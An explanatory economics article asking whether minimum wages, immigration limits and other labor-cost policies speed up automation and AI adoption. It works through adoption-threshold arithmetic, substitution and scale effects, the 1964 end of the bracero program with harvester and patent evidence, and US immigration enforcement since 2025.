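# Do policies that raise labor costs speed up AI automation?

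## When dearer labor should lead a firm to automate, and when it should not

Governments raise the cost of employing people in several ways. A minimum wage sets the lowest hourly pay a firm can offer, and a payroll tax adds a charge to each wage an employer pays. Limits on immigration reduce the number of available workers, and tariffs can move production from low-wage countries to places where labor costs more. Economists, employers and politicians have long argued that such policies also lead firms to replace workers with machines when workers are expensive or hard to hire. The argument has become more important because artificial intelligence (AI) can now do many tasks in offices, shops and call centers that older machines could not.

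Labor cost here means everything an employer pays for an hour of work, including payroll taxes, recruitment and compliance with labor regulations. Labor scarcity means that fewer workers are available at the going wage, whether or not the wage has yet risen. Automation means giving a machine or program a task that a worker did before.

The claim that expensive labor speeds up automation can mean three things: firms adopt existing machines sooner, engineers invent more labor-saving machines (which economists usually measure by counting patents), or, in the most recent version, AI in particular spreads faster. Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others, because a farm can buy a harvester that has been on sale for ten years, which involves no new invention, and some patented harvesters may never be bought. For most firms, taking up AI is a matter of adoption, since they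 buy access to a model that another company has built.

### The idea from Hicks to Zeira

The classic version of this argument appears in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, where the British economist John Hicks (1932) tried to explain why so many inventions save labor and so few save capital. Capital had grown faster than the workforce in Europe for several centuries, which made labor relatively expensive. Hicks argued that a change in relative prices is in itself "a spur to invention" that saves the more expensive input. He called inventions that arise this way "induced" and all others "autonomous".

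The same chapter distinguishes adopting known methods from inventing new ones. Hicks wrote that when labor becomes more expensive relative to capital, an economy can substitute capital for labor by making fewer of the goods that need much labor, by adopting known methods that were previously unprofitable, or by searching for new methods. He warned that this search may turn up a technique that would have been profitable even at the old prices, had anyone known of it. He thought that only inventions of this kind were a real danger to workers' incomes.

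Thirty years later H. J. Habakkuk applied the idea to economic history. *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) argues that American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones because American labor was expensive and scarce. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) discusses this alongside a similar argument by the historian Robert Allen about eighteenth-century cotton machinery such as the spinning jenny. Britain adopted these machines quickly and France and India slowly, which Allen explains by the lower wages in France and India, where replacing workers saved less money. Such comparisons are suggestive at best, since Britain and India differed in many ways besides wages.

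Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) models a producer's choice between a worker and a machine. In the model, innovations reduce the labor a task needs but raise the capital it needs, so a producer gains from adopting one only where wages are high enough relative to the cost of capital. High-productivity countries therefore adopt these innovations and others do not, which widens the productivity gap between them.

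### The adoption threshold

A version of the same comparison fits AI. Suppose that a worker does a task in one hour, at a labor cost of *w*. A program can also do it, at a machine cost of *c*, which includes the computing used on failed attempts. Somebody still has to review the program's output and correct its mistakes, and this takes a share *v* of an hour. The task then costs *w* by hand and *c* + *vw* with AI. The firm saves money by automating when

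*c* < (1 − *v*)*w*.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds its model of AI adoption on this condition. The model requires both methods to deliver output of the same acceptable quality, so *v* includes the cost of repairs, and an unreliable program doesn't look cheaper than it is.

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, the machine cost is $16, and checking the AI's output takes a quarter of an hour (*v* = 0.25). At a labor cost of $20 an hour, AI costs $21, including $5 for checking, so the worker is cheaper. If a new policy raises labor cost to $22, checking costs $5.50 and AI costs $21.50 in total, so AI is cheaper. The two methods cost the same at a labor cost of about $21.33.

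The same rise in labor cost changes nothing for tasks that lie far from the threshold:

| Machine cost | Cost with AI when labor costs $20 | Cost with AI when labor costs $22 | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $7.00 | $7.50 | AI at both levels |
| $16 | $21.00 | $21.50 | Worker at $20, AI at $22 |
| $40 | $45.00 | $45.50 | Worker at both levels |

At $20 an hour the firm automates any task with a machine cost below $15, and at $22 any task with a machine cost below $16.50. A 10 percent rise in labor cost therefore adds only the tasks with machine costs between $15 and $16.50. How much automation the rise causes depends on how many tasks fall in that range, which can't be inferred from the size of the rise or the general quality of the technology. For this reason alone, two industries facing the same minimum wage can respond quite differently. If machine costs are falling every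 year, a task at $16 will soon drop below $15 without any change in policy, so the wage rise only makes the firm automate it sooner.

Higher labor costs give a firm a weaker incentive to automate when people must check the AI's work, because checking also becomes more expensive. In the example, a $2 rise in labor cost increases AI's cost advantage by only $1.50. If the task needed 45 minutes of checking, the advantage would grow by 50 cents.

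The firm in the example is also worse off than before the wage rise. It paid $20 for the task when labor was cheaper and pays $21.50 now that it has automated. Automation offsets only part of the added cost, so the purchase of a machine does not show that the policy has made the firm more efficient.

The simple rule omits setup costs. Esposito and Zhang assume that an established firm already has the infrastructure to deploy AI, and they note that for a firm without it, the discounted future savings must also cover a fixed investment in integration. At a labor cost of $22, the firm saves 50 cents per task. If it performs the task 10,000 times a year, it saves $5,000, and a $20,000 integration project takes four years to pay for itself, ignoring interest. A competitor one-tenth the size would need forty years. A wage rise may therefore lead a high-volume firm to automate but not a low-volume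 one, and a firm of any size has reason to wait if it expects the next government to reverse the policy.

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimate that whether automation pays depends heavily on fixed costs. They identified 420 work tasks, across 263 occupations, that computer vision (software that interprets images) could in principle perform. They combined a survey of 3,778 experts on the accuracy each task requires with experiments on the cost of reaching that accuracy. For a single firm developing its own system, the tasks worth automating account for only about 11 percent of the wages paid for all these tasks. That share rises sharply when one supplier spreads the development cost over every firm that performs the task. The estimate covers only computer vision and takes wages as given. A forecast of the effect of labor-cost policy would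 need a different measure, such as how many more tasks would become worth automating if wages rose by a tenth.

Li and colleagues also allow a task to be partly automated. Accuracy gets much more expensive as it nears perfection, so it is often cheapest to use a fairly good system and have people handle the rest. In terms of the threshold, the firm also chooses *v*, because it can pay more for the machine and less for the checking. Suppose that a better model costs $20.50 per task and cuts checking from 25 percent of an hour to 5 percent. At a labor cost of $22, the weaker model is slightly cheaper, at $21.50 against $21.60. At $24, the better model is cheaper, at $21.70 against $22. Higher labor costs can therefore lead firms that already use AI to automate more of a task, which a count of adopting firms would not show.

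### Substitution and scale

The threshold compares two ways of doing a task the firm will do anyway, but a rise in labor costs also affects how much the firm produces. Economists separate the substitution effect, the shift from workers to machines when workers become relatively more expensive, from the scale effect, the fall in output when total costs rise. Producing less requires fewer workers and fewer machines.

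Dube and Lindner (2024), in *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, a survey of research on wage floors, give the standard formula. It applies to a competitive industry that uses labor and capital and passes its costs on in prices. Let *s* be labor's share of costs. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when their relative price changes, and let η be the percentage of sales lost when the price goes up by 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in wages then changes employment by

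−(1 − *s*)σ − *s*η percent.

The term with σ is the substitution effect and the term with η is the scale effect. Both reduce employment.

The two effects change the use of machines in opposite directions. At a given output, a 1 percent wage rise increases the use of machines by *s*σ percent. It also raises the price of the product by *s* percent, which reduces sales, and therefore the use of machines, by *s*η percent. The net change is *s*(σ − η) percent, so the industry buys more machines only if it can replace workers more easily than its customers can replace the product.

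The effect of a wage increase on automation depends on how strongly customers react to prices. As an illustration, suppose labor makes up 30 percent of costs, σ is 0.5, and wages rise by 10 percent. In a business whose customers hardly react to prices (η = 0.2), machine use rises by 0.9 percent and employment falls by 4.1 percent. In a factory that competes with imports (η = 2), machine use falls by 4.5 percent and employment by 9.5 percent. Machines per worker rise by about 5 percent in both, although the factory has fewer machines than before. Some studies of automation measure capital per worker and others count machines, and the two measures can move in opposite directions after the same policy.

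Evidence from Hungary fits this division. Harasztosi and Lindner (2019), whose results Dube and Lindner summarize, studied a minimum wage increase of about 60 percent. Revenue at firms exposed to the increase rose in local services and fell in manufacturing, where foreign competitors did not face the higher wage. Exposed firms also increased investment relative to other firms, so the substitution effect was present.

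### Raising prices, accepting lower profit and other responses

The formula assumes that firms pass on the whole of a cost increase and pay exactly the higher wage, but real firms can respond in other ways. *How Do Firms Respond to Minimum Wage Increases?* (Clemens, 2021) reviews a range of responses, including evading the law, raising prices, cutting noncash pay, demanding more effort, hiring more skilled workers and using more capital. Research on minimum wages gives some idea of how automation ranks among these responses.

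Raising prices appears to be firms' most important response to higher labor costs. Dube and Lindner report that most published studies find full pass-through, where a product's price rises by as much as the labor cost in it, though researchers usually have to estimate the rise in labor cost instead of observing it. In Hungary, consumers paid about three-quarters of the increase in the wage bill. Owners bore part of the rest, and profits at the most exposed firms fell by about a fifth of the increase in labor cost. Most studies from other countries also find that profits fall, usually modestly.

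Most American studies find little change in hours among people who keep their jobs, although cutting hours would seem an obvious way for firms to offset higher labor costs. In Germany, Burauel and colleagues (2020) found that contracted hours fell after the national minimum wage came in, but the hours people actually worked did not fall significantly.

A firm can also give up the labor-intensive activity by dropping a product, closing a branch or moving the work abroad. Moving abroad is an option for a call center but not for a restaurant, and a tariff makes it less attractive for goods the firm would then have to import. Some firms go out of business. Luca and Luca (2019) found that minimum wage increases raised the closure rate of restaurants, especially those that customers had rated poorly. All of these responses eliminate jobs without replacing workers with machines, so researchers cannot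 distinguish them from automation using employment data alone.

Employers may recover part of the cost increase. Of the 14 studies of staff turnover that Dube and Lindner tabulate, 12 find that workers leave less often after a minimum wage increase, which saves employers recruitment and training costs. Clemens and colleagues (2018) estimated that American employers recovered between 9 and 16 percent of the wage gain by providing less health insurance. Both offsets reduce *w*, the full cost of an hour of work. If they recover 70 cents of a $2 wage rise, the labor cost in the earlier example rises only to $21.30, just short of the crossing point, and the worker keeps the task.

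All of this evidence concerns wage floors, and it applies only partly to immigration limits. An employer facing a higher minimum wage can still find staff and charge customers more. When immigration limits reduce the number of workers, one employer can outbid another for those who remain, but the industry as a whole has to produce less, attract people from other industries or change its methods. The case that policy speeds up automation is therefore somewhat stronger for labor shortages than for wage floors, at least where a suitable machine exists.

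How quickly firms respond is also uncertain. Aaronson and colleagues (2018) proposed a model in which a restaurant chooses its mix of staff and equipment when it opens and cannot change it later. After a wage rise, old restaurants slowly close and new ones open with more equipment, so automation arrives years after the policy. Dube and Lindner are skeptical because most of the data do not show the growing job losses that the model implies.

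### Labor-saving and labor-complementing technology

Higher labor costs have a less clear effect on invention than on adoption. A higher wage makes it more rewarding to invent a machine that replaces a worker. But when fewer people work in an industry, an inventor has fewer potential users for any handheld tool. Before 2010, economic historians tended to follow the first line of reasoning and growth theorists the second.

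In the main model of Acemoglu's paper, the effect of labor scarcity on innovation depends on how technology changes the marginal product of labor, which is the output that one extra worker adds. An inventor chooses how advanced a technology to develop, weighing the cost of development against what the technology adds to the output of the firms that buy it. If an advance lowers the marginal product of labor, Acemoglu calls the technology strongly labor-saving, and labor scarcity encourages the advance. If an advance raises it, the technology is strongly labor-complementary, and labor scarcity discourages the advance.

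The reason is that if a better machine makes an extra worker less valuable, an extra worker also makes the better machine less valuable, by the same amount. With fewer workers, the machine is worth more, so the inventor puts more into developing it. A technology that complements workers is worth less when there are fewer of them, so its inventor puts in less.

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021), a study of patents after Mexican guest-worker labor ended on American farms, contrasts the tomato harvester with a new fertilizer. The harvester lets fewer people pick the same crop, so farmers will pay more for a harvester if pickers become scarce. The fertilizer makes the same land and labor yield a bigger crop, which workers still have to pick. If there are too few pickers, part of the extra crop rots in the field, so farmers have less reason to buy fertilizer. A loss of farm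 workers should therefore push inventors toward harvesters and away from fertilizers.

The same reasoning applies to a minimum wage, provided that employers still want fewer workers at higher wages once technology has adjusted. Acemoglu gives an example in which machines can take over tasks from labor. The market wage is 4, employment is 1/64 of a unit, and technology is at 0.75 on a scale where 1 would mean that machines do everything. A minimum wage of 5 raises technology to 0.8 and cuts employment to 1/125, a fall of about 49 percent. If technology had stayed at 0.75, employment in the same equations would have fallen by only about 28 percent. More jobs are lost in this example when technology adjusts because the new machines reduce what each remaining worker adds to output. Total output may rise or fall, depending on how much inventors were underinvesting before the minimum wage.

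It is much less clear how often real technology is labor-saving in this strict sense. Hicks called an invention labor-saving if it raises the value of capital by more than the value of labor, so both can rise. Acemoglu's definition requires the value of an extra worker to fall. That can never happen in the Cobb-Douglas production function, the form economists use most widely, and there labor scarcity always discourages technical advance. In models where machines take over tasks one by one, such as Zeira's, technology tends to be labor-saving.

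Wages have risen along with technology over the long run, which Acemoglu concedes makes labor-complementing technology the more plausible general description. But he shows that rising wages are also compatible with labor-saving technology. Past advances may have raised overall productivity and wages, even though the next machine, taken by itself, would lower the value of an extra worker. In a version of the model with several industries, the same fall in the supply of labor speeds up technology in some and slows it in others. Acemoglu concludes that the effect in practice is "an open empirical question".

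A minimum wage can discourage automation when the technology depends on low-wage workers. Downey (2021), as described by Dube and Lindner, considers technology that lets a firm replace a well-paid employee with a cheaper, less skilled one. A minimum wage raises the cost of the less skilled employee, so the firm has less reason to buy the technology.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a policy

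Theory alone cannot settle the size of the effect, or in some cases its direction, so the evidence has to come from actual policies. Simply comparing wages and machines is of little use, because a booming industry may raise pay and buy equipment at the same time even if neither affects the other. Researchers use three designs to address this problem.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it does not. Suppose that 10 of every 100 restaurants in each of two states have ordering screens. One state raises its minimum wage, and a year later the figure is 16 there and 13 in the other state. The first state's figure rose by 6, but 3 of those would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 3. This estimate is reliable only if both states would have followed the same trend without the policy, which isn't always the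 case. Seattle's economy, for example, was booming when the city raised its minimum wage, and researchers still argue over how much the boom distorts the estimates.

Researchers compare neighboring places across a border to make that assumption more believable. In the best-known example, Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage by 19 percent in April 1992, and in the adjoining counties of Pennsylvania, which did not. Places this close together share much of the same weather, customers and regional economy, but workers can also cross the border and owners can open new branches on either side. If an owner opens a restaurant in Pennsylvania that would otherwise have gone to New Jersey, the comparison counts a loss on one side and a gain on the other, and so exaggerates the effect of the policy. Results from a single border also may not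 hold elsewhere.

Researchers use instrumental variables when some of the things that change labor cost also affect purchases of machines. An instrument is something that shifts labor cost and affects the outcome only through that shift. San, for example, uses the distance between Mexico and the places where each crop grew as one predictor of how heavily the crop relied on Mexican workers. The estimate is the change in the outcome associated with the instrument, divided by the associated change in labor cost. If a new wage floor raises average pay in an industry by 4 percent and the industry's spending on machines by 2 percent, the elasticity of machine spending with respect to wages is 0.5.

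Dividing a policy's effect by the wage change it causes makes studies comparable. Dube and Lindner give the example of a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage that reduces employment by 1 percent. Employers reacted strongly if the increase raised actual wages by only 1 percent, but hardly at all if it raised them by the full 10 percent. The design's weak point is its assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through wages, which no data can fully prove. For instance, an employer who responds to a higher minimum wage by cutting health insurance faces a smaller rise in labor cost than the wage figures suggest, so the ratio understates how strongly firms respond to that cost.

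Even a sound estimate from any of these designs measures a difference between groups, which may not equal the effect on a whole country. Dube and Lindner make this point about investment. After minimum wages rose in Hungary and China, firms with many low-paid workers bought more equipment than other firms. But the other firms may have cut their own investment in response, and there is little direct evidence on how the market's total capital stock changed.

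## The end of Mexican guest-worker farm labor in 1964

On December 31, 1964, the United States ended the bracero program, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms on short contracts since 1942. Few policies have removed so many workers from one industry so quickly. Economists have compiled data on wages, machines and patents before and after the change, so they can use the case to test whether losing workers leads farms to adopt machines and inventors to develop new ones. US immigration enforcement since 2025 has made the case newly relevant.

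### The program and the reasons for ending it

The American and Mexican governments set up the program during the Second World War, when braceros worked on railroads, in mines and in construction as well as on farms. After the war nearly all of them worked on farms, mostly at harvest. In the mid-1950s almost half a million came each year, typically for six weeks to six months. Employers paid their wages and paid for their housing and transport.

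Critics said that braceros held down pay and took jobs from American farm workers. President Kennedy agreed with them when he reluctantly signed a two-year extension of the program in October 1961. In March 1962 his administration required growers to offer braceros at least the statewide average farm wage, which was well above the local rate in some regions. Congress let the underlying law expire at the end of 1964, under President Johnson. The stated aim was to improve pay and create jobs for domestic farm workers by shrinking the workforce.

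The decision to end the bracero program rested on weak evidence. Kennedy relied on a commission appointed in 1959 by Labor Secretary James Mitchell. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) point out in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* that the commission worked mainly from anecdotes and did not use the government's farm wage statistics. After the program ended, a later Labor Secretary, Willard Wirtz, declared the policy a success because farm wages had risen in 1965, without checking whether they had risen just as much in states that never had braceros. A few agricultural economists had expected the policy to fail. Jones and Christian predicted in 1965 that mechanization would cancel almost any gain in wages.

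### Wages and jobs after 1964

Clemens and colleagues were the first to test that prediction systematically. (Michael Clemens, who studies migration, is not the Jeffrey Clemens who studies minimum wages.) The team collected the number of braceros by state from the government's original printed reports, held in government archives and presidential libraries, because nobody had compiled the figures for most states. They grouped the states by the share of braceros among seasonal farm workers in 1955. In six states, including California, Texas and Arizona, the share was above 20 percent and averaged about a third. In a second group the average was 3 to 4 percent, and the remaining states had no braceros.

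Farm wages did not rise faster in the states that lost the most workers. According to NBER Digest's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary of the study, average real farm wages rose by roughly 14 percent between 1964 and 1969 in both groups of states that had used braceros, and by about 21 percent in states that had none.

Clemens and colleagues explain this with a model in which growers can produce a crop by a traditional method or by a mechanized one that needs less labor per acre. Growers use both methods only when the wage makes them equally profitable, because at any other wage all growers would prefer the same one. When workers leave, some growers switch to machines, and the remaining workers harvest the rest of the land at the old wage. No grower pays more than that, because a machine would be cheaper. If no machine exists for a crop, the wage can rise,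 but only until growers do better by planting something else or leaving the land fallow.

The model also predicts that in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of seasonal workers, wages would have risen about 12 percent if growers had kept the same equipment, methods and crops. If growers could have bought more of the same kind of equipment but not changed methods or crops, wages would have risen about 3 percent. Hourly wages in such a state actually fell by an estimated 1 percent relative to states without braceros, and even the top of the margin of error is a rise of less than 2 percent. In the published version of the study, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) again cannot rule out that there was no effect on wages, and they conclude that a model without changes in technology or crop mix does not fit the data.

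Some writers still credit the policy with raising pay. The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that favors lower immigration, calls 1965 a year of transition to higher farm wages and notes that the United Farm Workers union won a 40 percent raise for table grape pickers in 1966, from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour. The general rise is poor evidence for the policy's effect, because wages rose most where there had been no braceros. The grape contract is harder to dismiss, since a union has more bargaining power when growers cannot bring in workers from abroad. The wage statistics that Clemens and colleagues used cover all kinds of hired farm work, so they might not clearly show a gain limited to a few crops.

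Domestic workers did not take over the braceros' jobs. In the most affected states, growers hired somewhat more local people between 1964 and 1966, but so did growers in states that had never had braceros. Two years after the program ended, US Department of Agriculture researchers wrote that neither growers nor the state employment service had managed to recruit replacements.

Braceros probably did not stay on illegally in numbers large enough to prevent a labor shortage. Mexican records show that 179,298 braceros left Mexico in 1964 and 179,535 returned. Border Patrol arrests of Mexicans barely rose in the next few years, although the force had slightly more staff. But growers had some time to prepare, because the number of braceros had already fallen by more than half between the mid-1950s and 1964. Clemens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 1962 as the starting date, and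 the results hardly changed.

### Crops with a machine and crops without one

Growers adjusted differently depending on the crop. Clemens and colleagues took nine of the crops in which braceros mainly worked and compared output in states that had relied heavily on braceros with output elsewhere. The table shows their results alongside foreign workers' share of each crop's seasonal labor in 1964.

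| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal labor | Advanced machine available in 1964 | Relative output in bracero states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 26% | Harvester | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | 4% | Harvester | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | 20% | Thinning and weeding machines | Larger and longer fall |
| Lettuce | 55% | None | Large, lasting fall |
| Celery | 32% | None | Large, lasting fall |
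| Cucumbers (for pickling) | 27% | None | Large, lasting fall |
| Asparagus | 19% | None | Large, lasting fall |
| Strawberries (fresh) | 14% | None | Large, lasting fall |
| Citrus | 22% | None | Fall after 1962 |

More braceros worked in tomatoes than in any other crop. A harvesting machine that roughly doubled the amount one worker could pick had been on sale for several years, but few growers had bought it. Machines picked about half of one percent of California's tomatoes in 1961, 20 percent in 1965 (the first harvest without the program) and 70 percent in 1966, according to *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), an article from The Henry Ford, an American history museum. *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*, an article in the regional history magazine Soundings, puts the share at 80 percent in 1967 and more than 90 percent in 1968. By 1970 machines picked practically the whole crop.

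This does not prove that the policy caused the switch, because good machines often spread quickly once the first buyers have tried them. Clemens and colleagues compared California with Ohio, the only other state for which they found yearly figures. Ohio had almost no braceros, and its growers did not suddenly turn to machines after 1964. The comparison supports the usual account, but two states are a very small sample, and Ohio farms differed from Californian ones in other ways. California's growers would probably have bought harvesters eventually. The policy brought the purchases forward, but this evidence cannot establish by how many years.

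Despite mechanization, California's harvest of tomatoes for canning and sauces fell from 3.00 million tons in 1964 to 2.47 million in 1965, the first year after the program ended, according to the US Department of Agriculture's statistical series *California Processing Tomatoes, 1920-2006* (2007). The 1963 harvest had been just as small, so some of the fall may be ordinary variation. The price at the first delivery point rose from $25.30 to $35.40 a ton, and the 1965 crop sold for more in total than the 1964 crop. Buyers therefore seem to have borne part of the cost of the shortage. Output recovered to 3.14 million tons in 1966 and reached 4.90 million in 1968.

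The switch to machines favored large farms, as one would expect when machines have a high fixed cost. The Henry Ford reports that the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82 percent by 1971. A group of growers later sued the University of California, Davis, for spending heavily on the harvester without doing anything comparable for small farms.

Cotton was already much more mechanized. In 1964, machines harvested 78 percent of upland cotton, the main type grown in the United States, up from 8 percent in 1950. Clemens and colleagues found that after the program ended, mechanization advanced faster in states that had relied more on braceros. While the program was running, states also tended to mechanize more when they had fewer braceros. The results for sugar beets point the same way, but the data cover only one season after the program, 1965. Beet growers had harvested by machine since the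 early 1950s and used braceros for thinning and weeding. About 40 percent had mechanized that work too, but the machines did poorly with seed varieties that grew in clumps. In 1964, the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists said that the loss of hand labor was forcing the industry to move faster.

Lettuce growers had no harvester to buy. They began to cut less selectively and to pack more of the crop by machine, but production in the affected states still fell relative to elsewhere. The Center for Immigration Studies describes how other growers switched from moving fruit in boxes of 50 to 60 pounds, which workers lifted by hand, to using 1,000-pound bins that a forklift could carry. Such changes save labor without replacing the picker, so they would not appear in a count of harvesting machines.

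The shortage therefore led growers to automate a harvest if a workable machine was already on sale, and to produce less if none was. Clemens and colleagues write that changes in technology and output are important reasons why wages did not rise, but that their results do not rule out others.

### Patents for new harvesting machines

The tomato harvester is evidence only about whether ending the program sped up adoption, because its inventors had started work long before the program ended. The plant breeder Jack Hanna had begun selecting tomato plants whose fruit ripened together and could survive rough handling (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010). By 1949, engineers at Hanna's university, led by Coby Lorenzen, were designing a machine to pick the fruit.

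To study invention, San examined harvesting and mowing patents for 16 crops from 1948 to 1985. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labor in these crops in 1964 ranged from 55 percent in lettuce to 2 percent in tobacco. To link patents to crops, San searched the full text of each patent and assigned it to the first crop it named. (The study's text gives a total of 2,563 patents, but its counts for the 16 crops add up to 2,463.)

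After 1964 inventors patented much more for the crops that had lost the most workers. Each additional percentage point of foreign labor in a crop's 1964 workforce was associated with about 3.3 percent more patents a year. A typical difference between crops, 16.4 points (one standard deviation), corresponds to 71 percent more patents (e^(3.258 × 0.164) ≈ 1.71). That is nearly three more a year for the average crop, which had about four a year before 1965. When San weights patents by how often later patents cite them, the increase falls to 2.3 percent per point, which suggests that some of the additional inventions were minor.

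Patenting in the affected crops rose almost immediately and peaked three to four years after the program ended. Few machines go from idea to patent that fast, and San thinks some inventors already had nearly finished designs and needed only a small incentive to complete them. But patenting stayed high for at least 15 years, rather than later falling below its normal level as it should have if inventors had only filed existing ideas earlier.

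With so few crops, a single crop can sway the result. There were 26 tomato patents in the 17 years before 1965 and 95 in the next 21 years, while cotton patents fell from 494 to 278. Cotton growers had already bought most of the harvesters they needed, which could explain the fall better than the loss of braceros does. Grapes fit the theory badly. Only 3 percent of their seasonal workers were foreign, yet their patents rose from 13 to 124. Patents for lettuce, the most exposed crop, rose only from 9 to 16. When San used a simpler regression that gives less weight to crops with many patents, the effect fell from 3.3 to 1.5 percent per point. It remained statistically significant, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

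San also considered whether crops that used many braceros were about to attract more inventors anyway. Patenting in these crops had not been growing faster than in other crops before 1965. A crop's technology also did not predict its use of braceros, since crops that often appeared in the same patents, and so presumably posed similar technical problems, did not have similar shares of foreign labor. San's estimates based on distance from Mexico and on where people of Mexican origin lived in 1940 were somewhat larger than the main result.

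If the cause was a shortage of workers, the effect should be strongest for the most labor-intensive tasks, and San found this pattern. Harvesting took about half of all labor hours on the average crop, and each additional percentage point of foreign labor was associated with 3.1 percent more harvesting patents. The estimate was 0.9 percent for cultivation, which took 26 percent of the hours, and slightly below zero for soil work, which took about 15 percent. Neither of these two estimates differs clearly from zero. San uses labor intensity as a proxy for labor-saving technology because a patent's purpose is hard to detect automatically. For example, a 1973 patent for a grape harvester does not contain the words "labor", "work" or "replace".

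Farm owners still lost from the policy. San measured their losses using the price of farmland, which reflects the profits that buyers expect from it. In states that had used braceros, land in counties that grew more of the exposed crops lost value relative to land in other counties, and the gap lasted into the 1980s. Growers had fought to keep the program, and their losses count against the idea that a labor shortage benefits farmers by pushing them to modernize. Since wages did not rise either, San concludes that owners were worse off and workers no better off. The calculation leaves out any benefit to consumers or to industries that later used the inventions.

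San warns that farm technology may be more labor-saving than technology elsewhere, so other industries might respond less. (San also suggests that AI could slow further automation if it makes labor abundant.)

### Factories, cities and German regions

*The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar finding from American factories. Ethan Lewis (2011) found that areas that received more low-skilled workers in the early 1990s were slower to adopt factory automation, such as machine tools that follow programmed instructions. The link between labor supply and adoption is therefore not limited to farms, or to cases where workers leave.

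Abramitzky and colleagues studied a much larger restriction, the quotas Congress set in the 1920s, which eventually cut immigration from the affected countries from close to a million people a year to 150,000. The quotas were far tighter for Italy and Russia than for Germany and Ireland, so the researchers could compare places with similar numbers of immigrants but different countries of origin. As in the bracero case, American-born workers in the places that lost more immigrants did not gain. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Immigration on the Economy* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues), reported that these workers' earnings fell.

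Employers' responses differed by industry. Farmers bought more equipment and moved away from labor-intensive crops, much as they did after 1964. Mining companies had no adequate machines until the 1940s, and mining in the affected areas lost both workers and capital. In cities, Americans from other parts of the country and immigrants from Mexico and Canada, which the quotas did not cover, replaced the excluded Europeans one for one, so urban employers faced no lasting shortage. This is the main difference from the bracero result, and it suggests that an immigration limit will do little to speed up automation if employers can recruit from somewhere else.

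The quota studies conflict with San more directly on invention. Doran and Yoon (2020) found that inflows of low-skilled immigrants in the early twentieth century raised the overall rate of innovation in the United States, and that the quotas reduced it. The results may differ because Doran and Yoon counted inventions of every kind, while San counted harvesting machines. Immigrants who settle also buy goods and sometimes invent things themselves. Braceros went home after the season and spent little of their pay in the United States, so their departure was closer to a pure loss of labor.

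Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, distinguish the two kinds of invention in a more recent case. Between 1990 and 2006, about 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and most of those who found work took low-skilled jobs. From 1996, most West German states assigned newcomers to regions by quotas based on factors such as population and area, and those who moved away within three years lost their welfare benefits. Local demand for workers therefore had little influence on where they lived.

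Danzer and colleagues followed European patent applications from 127 regions and used a machine-learning model to identify those for automation. Where the low-skilled workforce grew by 10 percent, automation's share of patents fell by about 3.3 percentage points, which meant about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in an average region. The number of other patents hardly changed. The effect came mainly from large manufacturers and from inventions that improve production processes, which suggests that these firms were inventing for their own factories.

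The German evidence supports San on the direction of the effect but not on how long it lasts. In Germany the effect peaked in the fourth year and then faded toward zero, although the newcomers permanently enlarged the workforce. It also appeared only in regions where employers already had trouble finding workers. By the same reasoning, a policy that removes workers should speed up automation less where many people are looking for jobs.

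## US immigration enforcement since 2025

Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has greatly increased arrests of immigrants living in the United States without legal status. This policy mainly affects manual work, unlike the higher fee for skilled-worker visas. It reduces the supply of labor partly because many people who are not arrested stay home from work out of fear. The government has also made guest workers cheaper, which gives growers an alternative to machines, whereas growers lost their guest workers when the bracero program ended.

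### The fall in immigrant work

More than 750,000 immigrants left the US labor force in the first half of 2025, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited in *What replaces deported immigrant workers?*, a column by Binyamin Appelbaum of the New York Times reprinted in the Oman Observer. Such totals are uncertain because immigrants are hard to count in the Current Population Survey, the main monthly survey of American households, as Cox and East (2026) warn in *Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0*. The survey's figures imply an implausible increase of 3 million in the native-born adult population.

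Cox and East therefore studied immigrants who remained in the country. They divided the United States into 58 areas, mostly whole states, and identified those where arrests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) suddenly jumped between January and October 2025. Arrests in these areas rose by 114 percent relative to the others. The survey doesn't record legal status, so they looked at working-age immigrants who had no more than a high school education and worked in agriculture, construction, manufacturing or wholesale trade.

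Employment in this group fell by 4 percent relative to areas without a surge. Among men it fell by 5 percent, and men's average working time fell by two hours a week. For every additional man ICE arrested, about six others stopped working. The largest fall was in construction.

US-born workers did not gain. In the same four sectors, Cox and East can rule out a rise in US-born employment of more than 0.1 percentage points. Employment fell by 1.3 percent among US-born men with no more than a high school education. Pay did not clearly change for immigrants or US-born workers, so employers do not seem to have raised wages to attract replacements. Cox and East conclude that employers cut back, including on jobs that US-born workers usually do.

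These estimates probably understate the total effect. Arrests rose everywhere, so the comparison areas lost workers too, and the sample leaves out deported people. The results hold when Cox and East control for each area's exposure to tariffs, and the same areas showed no similar change when Trump first took office in 2017. But the data end in November 2025, only months after the surges began.

Cox and East did not measure automation, and the flat pay they found is compatible with both automation and lower output, as flat farm pay was after 1964. The job losses among US-born men suggest lower output. A builder who cannot find laborers has less work for carpenters and drivers, but if a machine replaced the laborers, the project could continue. Also, few employers could have chosen, bought and installed such a machine within a few months.

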